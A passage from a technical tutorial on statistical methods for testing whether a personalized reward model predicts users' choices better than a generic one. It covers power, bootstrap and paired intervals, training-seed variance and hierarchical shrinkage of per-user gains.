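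Picking one response out of four, as Community Alignment annotators do, also creates dependence between comparisons. Suppose the two models differ only in that the personalized one ranks response A first and the generic one ranks it last. The personalized model wins three disagreements if the user picks A and loses one if the user picks anything else. For a user who picks at random, wins minus losses has twice the variance it would have if the pairs were independent.

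If dependence doubled the noise variance throughout the running example, the standard error of the average would rise from 0.63 to 0.85 points and power would fall from 89% to 65%. An analysis that computes one gain per user and measures how those gains vary between users remains valid, because that variation includes the extra noise. However, a power calculation that treats pairs as independent judgements will still overestimate power.

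Treating the user as the unit of analysis doesn't help when many users judge the same prompts. For some pairs of responses, almost everyone prefers the personalized model's, perhaps because it has learned something general that the generic model missed. If all users see the same few pairs, the average gain depends on which pairs those were. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) analyzes this problem for psychology experiments, where participants respond to a sample of "targets" such as faces or words. The paper calls a design crossed when everyone responds to the same targets and nested when each person gets different ones.

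Suppose the true gain varies across response pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that this variation makes up about 5% of the variance in single comparisons.

| How 400 users judge 15 pairs each | Distinct pairs | Standard error of the average | Power for a 2-point gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gets different pairs | 6,000 | 0.63 points | 89% |
| 40 groups of 10 users, each group with its own pairs | 600 | 0.74 points | 77% |
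| Everyone gets the same pairs | 15 | 2.7 points | 12% |

With 15 shared pairs, the standard error can't fall below $10/\sqrt{15} = 2.6$ points, however many users take part. Judd and colleagues found this surprised many researchers, who assume that enough participants will always give adequate power. They cite a meta-analysis in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets. An analysis that accounts for variation between users but not between pairs would give a standard error close to 0.63 points when the real one is 2.7. If there were no average gain or loss, it would still give a significant result about 64% of the time.

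Judd and colleagues show that a nested design is always more powerful than a crossed one with the same number of responses per person, because it samples many more targets. When writing that many targets is impractical, they suggest giving each group of participants its own set, as in the middle row. When people type their own prompts into a chatbot, the design is automatically nested. Showing everyone a fixed list of prompts makes users easier to compare, but the average gain may not carry over to other prompts.

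### Simulation studies of items and raters

Related studies examine how to divide an annotation budget between more items and more ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to each of seven datasets in which several people had rated the same items, mostly for toxicity, hate speech or abuse. They used the fitted models to simulate human ratings, the outputs of an ideal model that matched the human distribution, and the outputs of a slightly worse model whose average on each item was off by a random amount. They then looked for the smallest budget at which the average p-value fell below 0.05, which is roughly equivalent to 75% power for a one-sided test.

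Homan and colleagues mainly measured the error in a model's average rating of each item. At a medium level of distortion, the required budget ranged from 2,000 ratings for the Stanford Toxicity dataset to 100,000 for a set of tweets about Brexit. The best division of the budget used 100 ratings per item, the largest number in their tables, for six of the seven datasets, and 10 for the other, a hate speech dataset. They also report that a cruder measure, the share of items on which one model beats the other, does better with more items and fewer ratings of each. Their tables only partly support this. For this measure, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 50 when the worse model was strongly distorted, but at the medium level it was again 100 for six datasets.

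These simulations treat every rating as coming from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead resampled real ratings from datasets that record who gave them. In DICES, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, so the researchers could sample conversations and people separately and keep each person's ratings together. In the Toxicity data, the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch, and the researchers sampled whole batches first, then comments and raters within them. For comparison, they also drew new raters for each item, ignoring who rated what. One of the simulated models matched the human ratings, and the other had 30% of its responses altered at random.

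| Data and measure | Smallest budget, raters ignored | Ratings per item | Smallest budget, raters tracked | Ratings per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES, average error | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxicity, average error | 500 | 9 | 1,000 | 20 |

When the simulation tracked raters, accuracy on Toxicity needed five times as many ratings to reach significance. The two DICES budgets did not change, partly because the study tried only nine budget sizes, but the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. With 20% of responses altered, accuracy on DICES needed 25,000 ratings when the simulation ignored raters. When the simulation tracked raters, accuracy did not reach significance even at 50,000 ratings, the largest budget tested.

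*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies that collected one rating for each of $n$ documents with studies that collected two ratings for each of $n/2$. Single ratings gave consistently more stable rankings of the systems. This is compatible with the earlier finding in favor of more raters per item, because the two findings concern different targets. More raters per item help a lot when a model has to match the whole distribution of opinion about an item, since one rating reveals very little of that distribution. If each rating is just another noisy score for a system, rating a new item helps more than rating an old one again.

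Per-user gains are measured against the user's own choices. Another person's judgement of the same pair measures a different preference, so "40 ratings per item" can't be used to decide how many comparisons each user should supply. The closest equivalent is showing the same person the same pair again, to average out careless or arbitrary choices. Evan Miller's analysis of repeated answers from a language model suggests that repeating pairs is usually a poor use of the budget. In his example, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, while answering twice as many questions once each cuts it by half.

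The effect of tracking people does carry over. The same raters' opinions recur across items in these datasets, just as a user's true gain recurs across that user's comparisons, and an analysis that ignores this recurrence overstates the evidence in both cases. The effect of the measure probably carries over too, so researchers should plan with the measure they will report, because a budget calculated for accuracy may be wrong for log-likelihood.

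### Estimating power by simulation from a pilot

In real studies, the number of comparisons varies by user, some pairs share ratings, and some prompts are shown to several users. No simple formula accounts for all of this, but a simulation can. The steps below assume a small pilot in which both models have predicted the choices of a few dozen users.

1. Choose the smallest average gain that would matter in practice, for example 2 points, instead of the pilot's measured gain. With 50 users and 15 comparisons each, the measured gain has a standard error of 1.8 points.

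2. Use the pilot to estimate the disagreement rate, the number of comparisons per user, and how often pairs share a rating task or a prompt. Evan Miller advises drawing whole clusters when estimating variances from part of a dataset, which here means keeping all of a user's comparisons together. Fifty users are enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within about 3 points.

3. Pick several values for the spread, such as 0, 5 and 10 points. A pilot of this size can't settle it, and when the true spread is 5 points the estimate could easily come out at 0 or at 9. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* shows how to convert variance estimates from earlier experiments into the shares of total variance that an online calculator by Westfall, Kenny and Judd requires. In its worked example, differences between participants in the size of the effect make up less than 0.1% of the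 variance, so small shares are not unusual.

4. Simulate a full study. Give each user a true gain $\delta_u$ drawn from a distribution with the chosen average and spread, and no larger in either direction than that user's disagreement rate $d_u$. For each comparison, let only the personalized model be right with probability $(d_u + \delta_u)/2$ and only the generic model with probability $(d_u - \delta_u)/2$. Where users rate several responses together, simulate the ratings and then form the pairs. Where users share prompts, add a random effect for each prompt. Then simulate a study as small as the pilot and check that measured gains vary between users about as much as they did in the real one.

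5. Run the planned analysis, with users as the unit, on 2,000 simulated studies. The share that show a significant gain in the right direction is the power, accurate to within about 2 points.

6. Set the average gain to zero, keep the spread, and repeat. The analysis should now give a significant result about 5% of the time. If it does so much more often, it is ignoring some dependence in the data, and the power from the previous step is meaningless.

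7. Vary the number of users and the comparisons per user within the budget, including the comparisons needed for adaptation. For the 400 × 15 design, power for a 2-point gain is 93% if the spread is zero and 75% if it is 10 points, so a cautious researcher would recruit more than 400 people.

8. Report the assumed gain, the spread, the disagreement rate and the number of prompts along with the power. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* recommends reporting every parameter that went into the calculation, and describes two packages for the R programming language, *simr* and *mixedpower*, that automate much of the work.

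If a large dataset already exists, researchers can avoid most of the assumptions by resampling it. Baker and colleagues drew random subsets of participants and trials from full datasets, 10,000 times for each design, and calculated the power at each subset size. Researchers can do the same with users and comparisons, as long as the full dataset is large enough to give a trustworthy estimate of the gain.

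## Bootstrap intervals for average and individual gains

The power formulas need values for the spread and the noise, which researchers can only guess before a study. Once they have data, the bootstrap measures the error of the average gain directly. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population, redraws it thousands of times, and records how much the average moves. Since the average is over users, the bootstrap should redraw users:

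1. For each user, record which held-out comparisons the personalized model got right and which the generic model got right.
2. Draw 400 users at random from the 400, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn user brings all their comparisons and both models' predictions.
3. Compute the average gain of the drawn users.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
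5. Sort the 10,000 averages. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% percentile interval.

If the measured gain in the running example is 2 points, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2. Each user's measured gain already contains the noise in that person's comparisons, so redrawing the comparisons within each drawn user counts the noise twice and inflates the standard error from 0.63 to 0.84 points.

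With hundreds of users, a formula gives almost the same answer. Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated, and gives a clustered standard error instead. With users as the clusters, it simplifies to

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_u \left(t_u - n_u\hat\delta\right)^2}$$

where $t_u$ is user $u$'s tally (wins for the personalized model minus wins for the generic one), $n_u$ is that user's number of comparisons, $N$ is the total, and $\hat\delta$ is the total tally divided by $N$. The bootstrap is more useful for estimates without a simple formula, such as the median gain across users. Both methods need many users. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, intervals from the clustered formula contained the true value too rarely when datasets were small, so neither method is safe for a pilot with ten people.

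### Redrawing comparisons, users or prompts

What a bootstrap redraws determines which population its interval describes. A pair-level bootstrap draws 6,000 single comparisons without grouping them by user. Its standard error of 0.58 points would be right for a study in which 6,000 people judged one pair each. A bootstrap that keeps all 400 users and redraws comparisons within each one gives an interval for the same 400 people making new comparisons. The user-level bootstrap gives an interval for new people from the same population, with their own prompts and adaptation data.

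If users share prompts, the user-level interval applies to new users judging the same prompts. To cover new prompts as well, researchers can resample users and prompts separately and keep the sampled users' comparisons on the sampled prompts. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes this method for experiments where participants respond to a set of items. If a sampled participant never saw a sampled item, that pair contributes no data.

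Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out how accurate this method is. In Owen's model, each observation is the sum of a user effect with variance $\sigma_A^2$, an item effect with variance $\sigma_B^2$, and noise with variance $\sigma_E^2$. The true variance of the mean is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_E^2 + \nu_A\sigma_A^2 + \nu_B\sigma_B^2\right)$$

and the variance that the bootstrap reports is larger, at approximately

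$$V + \frac{2}{N}\left(\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2\right)$$

Here $\nu_A$ is the average number of observations that share a user with a given observation, including that observation, and $\nu_B$ is the same for items. The method triples the noise term. Owen considers this acceptable when the noise doesn't dominate, as in film ratings, where the average Netflix rating shares its film with about 56,200 others. The noise does dominate in per-user gains. The next table gives the standard errors, in points, that the formulas produce for the designs from the last section, in which 400 users judge 15 pairs each and the gain varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points.

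| How users share pairs | True value | Pair-level | User-level | Users and prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gets different pairs | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| 40 groups of 10, each with its own pairs | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Everyone gets the same 15 pairs | 2.7 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.7 |

When everyone types their own prompts, redrawing prompts as well as users widens the interval unnecessarily, which lowers the power to detect a 2-point gain from 89% to about 48%. When everyone judges the same 15 pairs, the interval has the correct width only if both users and pairs are redrawn. For the middle design, the simplest approach is to redraw whole groups, since no pair appears in more than one group.

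Owen also suggests subtracting twice the pair-level variance from the users-and-prompts variance. This gives the right answer in the first two rows, though Owen warns that the result can be negative. Owen also cites a proof by McCullagh (2000) that no bootstrap is exact for this kind of data.

Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, tested bootstrap methods on clicks on Facebook's ads, search results and news feed. They repeatedly split users into two groups that Facebook had treated identically, so any significant difference was a false positive. With two weeks of search data, resampling single observations gave false positives nearly 50% of the time, while resampling users gave about the right rate. They also simulated experiments in which the treatment helped some ads and hurt others, with no effect on average. In one moderate case, the 95%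 intervals from resampling users contained the true value only 87.5% of the time. Resampling both users and ads gave intervals that were slightly too wide.

The second result matters more for personalization. Prompt difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out of the gain. But if the personalized model is better on some prompts and worse on others, that variation remains, and a test on identically treated groups can't detect it.

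### The average user and the average comparison

The steps above give every user equal weight. Dividing the total tally by the total number of comparisons instead gives more weight to users who supply more data. The two averages are equal if every user supplies the same number of comparisons, such as 15, but they can differ a great deal otherwise.

Suppose 360 users supply 10 comparisons each and 40 heavy users supply 60 each, again 6,000 in total. The personalized model has learned the heavy users' preferences well and gains 6 points on average for them but loses 1 point for everyone else.

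| Weighting | Average gain | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each user counts equally | −0.3 points | −1.7 to 1.1 |
| Each comparison counts equally | 1.8 points | 0.4 to 3.2 |

One analysis finds a significant gain and the other doesn't, with the same data and almost the same standard error. Both are correct. A randomly chosen user loses slightly, and a randomly chosen comparison is more likely to go the personalized model's way. In general,

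$$\delta_{\text{comparison}} - \delta_{\text{user}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(n_u, \delta_u)}{\bar n}$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of comparisons per user. The two averages therefore differ only if the gain is related to how much data people supply. I would expect this in personalization, since people who supply more held-out comparisons have usually supplied more for adaptation too.

A developer who wants to improve as many responses as possible might prefer to weight by comparison, but anyone claiming that personalization "helps users" should weight by user. Researchers should choose the weighting before they see the results and use it inside the bootstrap too. For the comparison-weighted average, they must divide each redrawn sample's total tally by that sample's total number of comparisons, because both totals vary with how often heavy users are drawn.

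### Paired and unpaired intervals

Many evaluations report a separate interval for each model's accuracy. Suppose the generic model scores 60% and the personalized one 62% on the same 6,000 comparisons. Suppose also that each model's accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, because some people are more predictable than others. There are three ways to compare the models on this data.

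| Method | Result | Apparent conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate intervals | 58.4% to 61.6% and 60.4% to 63.6% | They overlap |
| Unpaired interval for the difference | −0.2 to 4.2 points | No significant gain |
| Paired interval for the difference | 0.8 to 3.2 points | Significant gain |

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a very strict test for a difference. If two accuracies have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 3.92 standard errors. An unpaired test at the 5% level requires a difference of 2.77 standard errors, because the errors of two independent estimates partly offset each other. Requiring separate intervals is therefore equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level, even if the two models were evaluated on different comparisons.

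Here they faced the same comparisons, which makes the error smaller still. Miller gives the paired standard error as

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. In the example, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. With $r = 0$ the difference has a standard error of 1.12, and with the correlation of 0.69 that these figures imply, it is 0.63. Miller recommends publishing the correlation so that readers can do this calculation themselves. In a bootstrap, the pairing survives only if each drawn user keeps both models' predictions. Code that draws one set of users for the personalized model and another for the generic one produces the unpaired interval.

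Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models on benchmarks with right and wrong answers and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This rule would overestimate the paired standard error for a personalized model that rarely departs from the generic one. If two reward models disagree on 5% of 6,000 comparisons, the paired standard error is about 0.29 percentage points (ignoring differences between users), but the rule gives 0.63.

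Software now automates much of this work. For example, the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired comparisons and clustered errors. Such tools seem needed because *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Why five training runs are not enough

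Researchers often train a model several times with different random seeds, which determine things like the initial weights and the order of the training data, and report the average score plus or minus the standard deviation across runs. This standard deviation measures how much the score varies with the seed, but not how much it depends on the users or comparisons in the test set, because every run is tested on the same ones. If the 400 users are unusually easy to personalize for, all five runs will score well.

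Wang illustrates this with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and both give the same answers every time, so repeated runs show no variation. But a different set of 100 questions would typically change each score by about 5, which is much more than the difference of 2 between the models.

Suppose the measured gain in the running example has a standard deviation of 1 point across five training runs. The standard error of the five-run average, counting only training luck, is $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$ points. The full variance adds the two terms from the last section:

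$$\text{Var}(\hat\delta) \approx \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}{U}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation across runs and $S$ is the number of runs. The standard error is now 0.77 points. However many runs the researchers add, it can't fall below 0.63, and however many users they add, it can't fall below 0.45. Treating five scorings of 6,000 comparisons as 30,000 independent comparisons would give 0.26, which is far too small.

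*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a method called the Multi-Bootstrap to combine these sources of variation. Each repetition draws training runs and test examples separately, both with replacement, and averages over the drawn runs and examples. For personalization, it would draw whole users instead of test examples. If each personalized model starts from the same checkpoint as a generic model, the bootstrap draws the two as a pair. Otherwise, it draws each model's runs separately.

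They applied it to BERT, an early language model, which they trained 25 times with each of two methods for reducing gender bias. The second method appeared to reduce the bias further. Redrawing only the training runs gave a p-value of 0.005, which an analysis based only on those runs would have reported as a highly significant improvement. Redrawing only the 60 occupations in the test gave 0.053, and redrawing both gave 0.132.

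With only five runs, the formula is safer than the bootstrap. Resampling five runs understates the variance between them by a fifth on average, and five values give an imprecise estimate of that variance with either method. The size of the seed effect is also hard to guess. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found that the number of significant differences was higher than chance would produce on one benchmark and lower on another.

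A single training run can support a claim about the model it produced, which may be all a company needs before releasing that model. A claim that a personalization method works requires several runs, because another team using the method would get a different model.

Some personalized models can also give different answers to the same question without any retraining, for example when a language model writes out its reasoning before choosing a response. Wang found that this noise was larger than the noise from the choice of questions on most benchmarks. Averaging several answers reduces it. A reward model that directly outputs a score gives the same answer each time, so averaging has no effect. With either kind of model, the user's own choice is still a single noisy observation.

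### Intervals for one user

Bootstrapping each user separately, by redrawing that person's 15 comparisons, can produce an interval that excludes zero even when an exact test finds no significant gain. For a user with four disagreements, all won by the personalized model, the measured gain is 4/15, or 27 points, and the percentile interval runs from 7 to about 50 points. The exact sign test for the same user gives $p = 0.125$.

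The bootstrap fails here because it resamples only the observed comparisons. The user's data contain four wins, eleven agreements and no losses, so no resample can contain a loss. A resample has zero gain only if all 15 draws are agreements, which happens with probability $(11/15)^{15}$, or about 1%. This is below the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval excludes zero.

The failure is more obvious for a user with no disagreements. Every redrawn sample shows a gain of exactly zero, so the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that 15 comparisons are enough to be certain that personalization makes no difference to this person. About 14 of the 400 users would get such an interval.

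An exact interval avoids both problems. It contains every win rate on disagreements that the exact test would not reject, and for four wins out of four it runs from 40% to 100%. With a disagreement rate of $d$, a win rate of $w$ gives a gain of $d(2w-1)$. If this user's disagreement rate is 20%, the rate across all users, the interval for the gain runs from −4 to 20 points. If no disagreements are observed, the win rate could be anything, so the interval covers every possible gain from −20 to 20 points.

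A Bayesian interval comes from using the data to update a prior, which describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. A comparison has three possible outcomes (win, loss and agreement), and a convenient prior for them works like imaginary comparisons added to the real ones. A flat prior adds one of each outcome. A prior with 8 wins, 8 losses and 63 agreements represents a belief that the models disagree about 20% of the time and that gains are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points.

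| 95% interval for the gain, in points | Four disagreements, all won | No disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentile bootstrap | 7 to about 50 | 0 to 0 |
| Exact, assuming 20% disagreement | −4 to 20 | −20 to 20 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | −1 to 47 | −16 to 16 |
| Bayesian, prior spread of 5 points | −5 to 13 | −8 to 8 |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* provides the main evidence against normal and bootstrap intervals at this size. Each of its experiments simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. When two models answered the same questions, both intervals contained the true difference much too rarely in the smaller evaluations, while Bayesian intervals that modelled the pairing contained it about 95% of the time. Even for a single model's accuracy on 100 questions, the normal interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

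The main simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because they draw the true accuracies from the same flat prior that the method assumes. In further simulations with mismatched priors, its coverage was still generally no worse than that of normal intervals. These results apply to each user's 15 comparisons but aren't evidence against the user-level bootstrap for the average, which resamples 400 independent users.

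For a single user, the choice of prior matters more than the data. With the flat prior, the first user's estimated gain is 22 points and the probability of any gain is 97%. With the narrower prior, the estimate is 4 points and the probability is 82%. The flat prior is less neutral than it sounds, because it implies an expected disagreement rate of two thirds between the models and makes gains of 40 points unremarkable. The narrower prior is more realistic if the spread is about 5 points, but its 79 imaginary comparisons outweigh the 15 real ones, so its estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Testing the assumption requires more than one user's data, and the other 399 users provide it.

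## Hierarchical models and shrinkage for estimating each user's gain

A hierarchical model estimates one user's gain from that user's comparisons and everyone else's results together. It has two layers. A user's measured gain $x_u$ is the true gain plus sampling noise, and the true gains vary around the population average:

$$x_u = \delta_u + e_u, \qquad e_u \sim N(0,\ \sigma^2/n), \qquad \delta_u \sim N(\delta,\ \tau^2)$$

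Here $N$ stands for a bell curve with the given mean and variance. Before looking at a user's comparisons, we already have a rough estimate of that user's gain, which is the population average, with variance $\tau^2$. The comparisons supply another estimate, $x_u$, with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The most accurate way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one over its variance, which gives

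$$\hat\delta_u = w\,x_u + (1-w)\,\delta, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n} = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

In the running example, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is about 80, so the population average counts for as much as 80 comparisons, and the user has only 15. The weight on the user's own result is 15/95, or 0.16. A user whose personalized model won three disagreements and lost none has a measured gain of 20 points. The estimate is $0.16 \times 20 + 0.84 \times 2$, or about 5 points. This pull toward the average is called shrinkage. (The narrow prior in the last section, with its 79 imaginary comparisons, was nearly the same calculation with an average gain of zero.)

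The remaining uncertainty about the user's gain has a standard deviation of $\tau\sqrt{1-w}$. The table shows how both figures change with more data, for a user whose measured gain is 20 points in every case.

| Held-out comparisons | Weight on the user's own result | Estimated gain | Remaining standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.16 | 5 points | 4.6 points |
| 45 | 0.36 | 8 points | 4.0 points |
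| 80 | 0.50 | 11 points | 3.5 points |
| 320 | 0.80 | 16 points | 2.2 points |

Across all users, shrinkage reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated gains from 11.5 points to 4.6. Giving every user the population average of 2 points would reduce it to 5.0, so with 15 comparisons per user, almost all the improvement comes from using the population average and very little from the user's own data.

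*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) traces the theory to Charles Stein, who showed in 1955 that separate averages are not the best way to estimate three or more means at once. In the best-known demonstration, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used 18 baseball players' batting averages after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The formula put a weight of 0.21 on each player's own record, close to the weight in the running example. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 (on a transformed scale) and gave a better estimate for 15 of the 18 players.

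Efron and Morris also estimated rates of a parasitic infection in 36 cities in El Salvador, where sample sizes differed. The highest measured rate was very noisy, and after shrinkage that city ranked well below the city with the second-highest measured rate. Rankings reverse in the same way when users supply different amounts of data. In the running example, a user with a measured gain of 20 points on 5 comparisons has an estimate of 3 points after shrinkage, while a user with a measured gain of 10 points on 60 comparisons has an estimate of 5.

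### Estimating how much users differ

The weight depends on $\tau^2$, which researchers can estimate from the same 400 measured gains. The variance of those gains is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$, so subtracting the expected noise leaves the real differences:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \text{Var}(x_u) - \hat\sigma^2/n$$

In the example, this is $0.0158 - 0.0133 = 0.0025$, a spread of 5 points. Its standard error is roughly $0.0158\sqrt{2/399} = 0.0011$, so a 95% interval for the spread runs from about 2 to 7 points. The study can therefore show that users differ, but it gives little information about which ones gain, since only about one of the 400 users would reach a 95% probability of having a true gain above zero.

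Exercise scientists have the same problem when they ask whether training works better for some people than for others. *How to Construct, Conduct and Analyze an Exercise Training Study?* recommends taking the variance of the changes in the trained group and subtracting the variance of the changes in an untrained control group. A comparison of two reward models has no control group, so the noise estimate has to come from the variation among each user's comparisons.

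Researchers should pool this scatter across users. A user with no disagreements has zero scatter, so an analysis that relied on that user's scatter alone would set the weight to one and treat the gain as exactly zero.

The subtraction also assumes that comparisons are independent, and it can be very inaccurate when they aren't. If shared rating tasks double the noise variance, as in an earlier example, and the analysis subtracts only the independent part, then 400 users with identical true gains would appear to have a spread of 11.5 points.

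A split-half correlation is a good check on this. Researchers randomly divide each user's conversations into two halves, compute the user's gain in each half, and correlate the two gains across users. As long as pairs from one rating task stay together, the noise in the two halves is independent, so only real differences between users produce a correlation. In the running example, the expected correlation is $r = 0.086$, with a standard error of 0.05. A single split would give a significant result only about half the time, so averaging over many random splits is better. The standard correction for using half the data, $2r/(1+r)$, gives 0.16, the same as the shrinkage weight.

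The weight is also the reliability of the measured gains, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between users. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) calculates reliabilities for leaderboards of AI agents in a similar way, by splitting the variance in 29,923 successes and failures among models, tasks, benchmarks and the software around each model.

To test whether $\tau$ is zero, researchers can shuffle conversations among users, keeping the number per user fixed, and recompute the variance of the gains each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a variance at least as large as the observed one. Software that fits hierarchical models often offers a likelihood-ratio test instead. Its usual p-value is about twice what it should be, because a variance can't be negative, so zero is at the edge of the possible range.

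### A logistic model for right and wrong predictions

A bell curve is a rough description of a tally that often consists of three wins and losses. Logistic regression works with the right and wrong predictions directly. Give each comparison two rows of data, one for the generic model ($m=0$) and one for the personalized model ($m=1$), and let $y=1$ when that model's prediction is right. For user $u$ and prompt $i$,

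$$\text{logit}\,P(y_{uim}=1) = \beta_0 + a_u + b_i + c_{ui} + (\beta_1 + g_u + h_i)\,m$$

where $\text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The terms are:

- $a_u$: how predictable this user is for either model
- $b_i$: how easy this prompt is for either model
- $c_{ui}$: the fact that both predictions face the same choice by the same user
- $\beta_1$: the personalized model's average advantage
- $g_u$: how far this user's advantage departs from the average
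- $h_i$: how far this prompt's advantage departs from the average

The terms $a$, $b$, $c$, $g$ and $h$ each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and fitting the model estimates each curve's standard deviation. Statisticians call these terms random effects and the $\beta$ terms fixed effects. A model with both is a mixed-effects model.

On comparisons where the two models disagree, everything that the two rows share cancels, as it did in McNemar's test:

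$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{personalized model right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \beta_1 + g_u + h_i$$

Researchers can therefore fit this shorter model to the 1,200 disagreements alone. In the notation of most R packages, it is `win ~ 1 + (1 | user) + (1 | prompt)`. If every prompt appears only once, they must drop the prompt term because they can't distinguish prompt effects from noise.

User $u$'s gain is approximately $d_u(2p_u - 1)$, where $d_u$ is the user's disagreement rate and $p_u$ is the resulting win rate on an average prompt. In the running example, $\beta_1$ is about 0.2, which corresponds to winning 55% of disagreements. A standard deviation of about 0.5 for $g_u$ corresponds to a spread of 5 points.

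A Bayesian fit also needs priors. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 is reasonable for $\beta_1$, because at 20% disagreement it puts the average gain between −9 and 9 points with 95% probability. For the standard deviations of $g_u$ and $h_i$, an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 favours small differences but allows large ones. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses this exponential prior for all the random effects in its model of whether people classify cells correctly. Researchers should refit with a wider and a narrower prior, because with 15 comparisons per user the prior still has some influence on the estimates.

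Published evaluations use several versions of this model. In *PLURAL* (2026), people chose between responses from a new language model and the unmodified one. The paper fits `chosen_ours ~ 1 + (1 | participant) + (1 | question) + (1 | country)` and estimates that people preferred the new model 66% of the time. When the outcome is a choice between two systems, the participant term already measures how much each person favours one of them.

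That isn't true when the outcome is a rating. Kirk and colleagues collected 16 ratings from each participant, covering four models in four domains, and analyzed them with one random effect per participant. This effect captures how generously a person rates overall, but the analysis assumes that switching models changes everyone's ratings by the same amount. It can therefore estimate average differences between models but not $\tau$. If people respond differently to a model, the intervals for the average differences can also be too narrow. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) includes the missing term, an effect for each listener's view of each speech system.

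For average effects, mixed models and the bootstrap should roughly agree if both account for users. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) checked this on people's choices between stories. Its mixed model, with effects for story pairs and annotators, agreed with a bootstrap that resampled annotators. A bootstrap that resampled story pairs and ignored annotators gave more significant results.

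### Probabilities of benefit and harm

A hierarchical model gives each user a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value of that user's true gain is, given the data. The next table summarizes the posteriors from the bell-curve model for four users with 15 comparisons each.

| Measured gain | Estimated gain | Probability of any gain | Probability of a gain above 5 points | Probability of a loss above 5 points |
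| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −20 points | −1.5 points | 37% | 8% | 22% |
| 0 | 1.7 points | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| 20 points | 4.8 points | 85% | 49% | 2% |
| 40 points | 8.0 points | 96% | 74% | under 1% |

In this population, 66% of users truly gain from personalization, so a user with no data has a 66% probability of gaining. A measured gain of 20 points raises that probability only modestly, to 85%. For the user who measured −20 points, switching personalization off would still give up a 37% chance of a gain.

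*HB-PVI* (Olayinka, 2026) uses such probabilities to decide whether to personalize. It adapts a system that recognizes daily activities from phone sensors to each of 47 people, and models each person's gain hierarchically. Its rule allows personalization only if the probability of a gain above a chosen minimum is at least 90% and the probability of a loss is at most 10%. With a minimum of 1 point, its main setting, the rule kept the generic system for all 47 people. In the running example, the same rule would accept only users with measured gains of 33 points or more, who make up between 1% and 2% of all users.

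Papers often report the share of users who improved, but that share depends heavily on how improvement is defined. In Olayinka, with ten labelled examples per person, the most successful method improved recognition for 72.3% of people, but only 10.6% gained more than 1 point, and 4.3% lost more than 1 point. The average gain was 0.2 points. These shares are calculated from measured gains, so they include noise.

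Noise alone can make many users appear to improve. Suppose personalization changes no one's true accuracy, but the two models still disagree on 20% of comparisons. With 15 comparisons per user, about 38% of users will appear to improve, 38% will appear to get worse, and 24% will show no change. About 19% of all users will appear to gain more than 10 percentage points. The share who appear to improve grows with the number of comparisons per user, because ties become rarer. It would be 17% with two comparisons and would approach 50% with very many.

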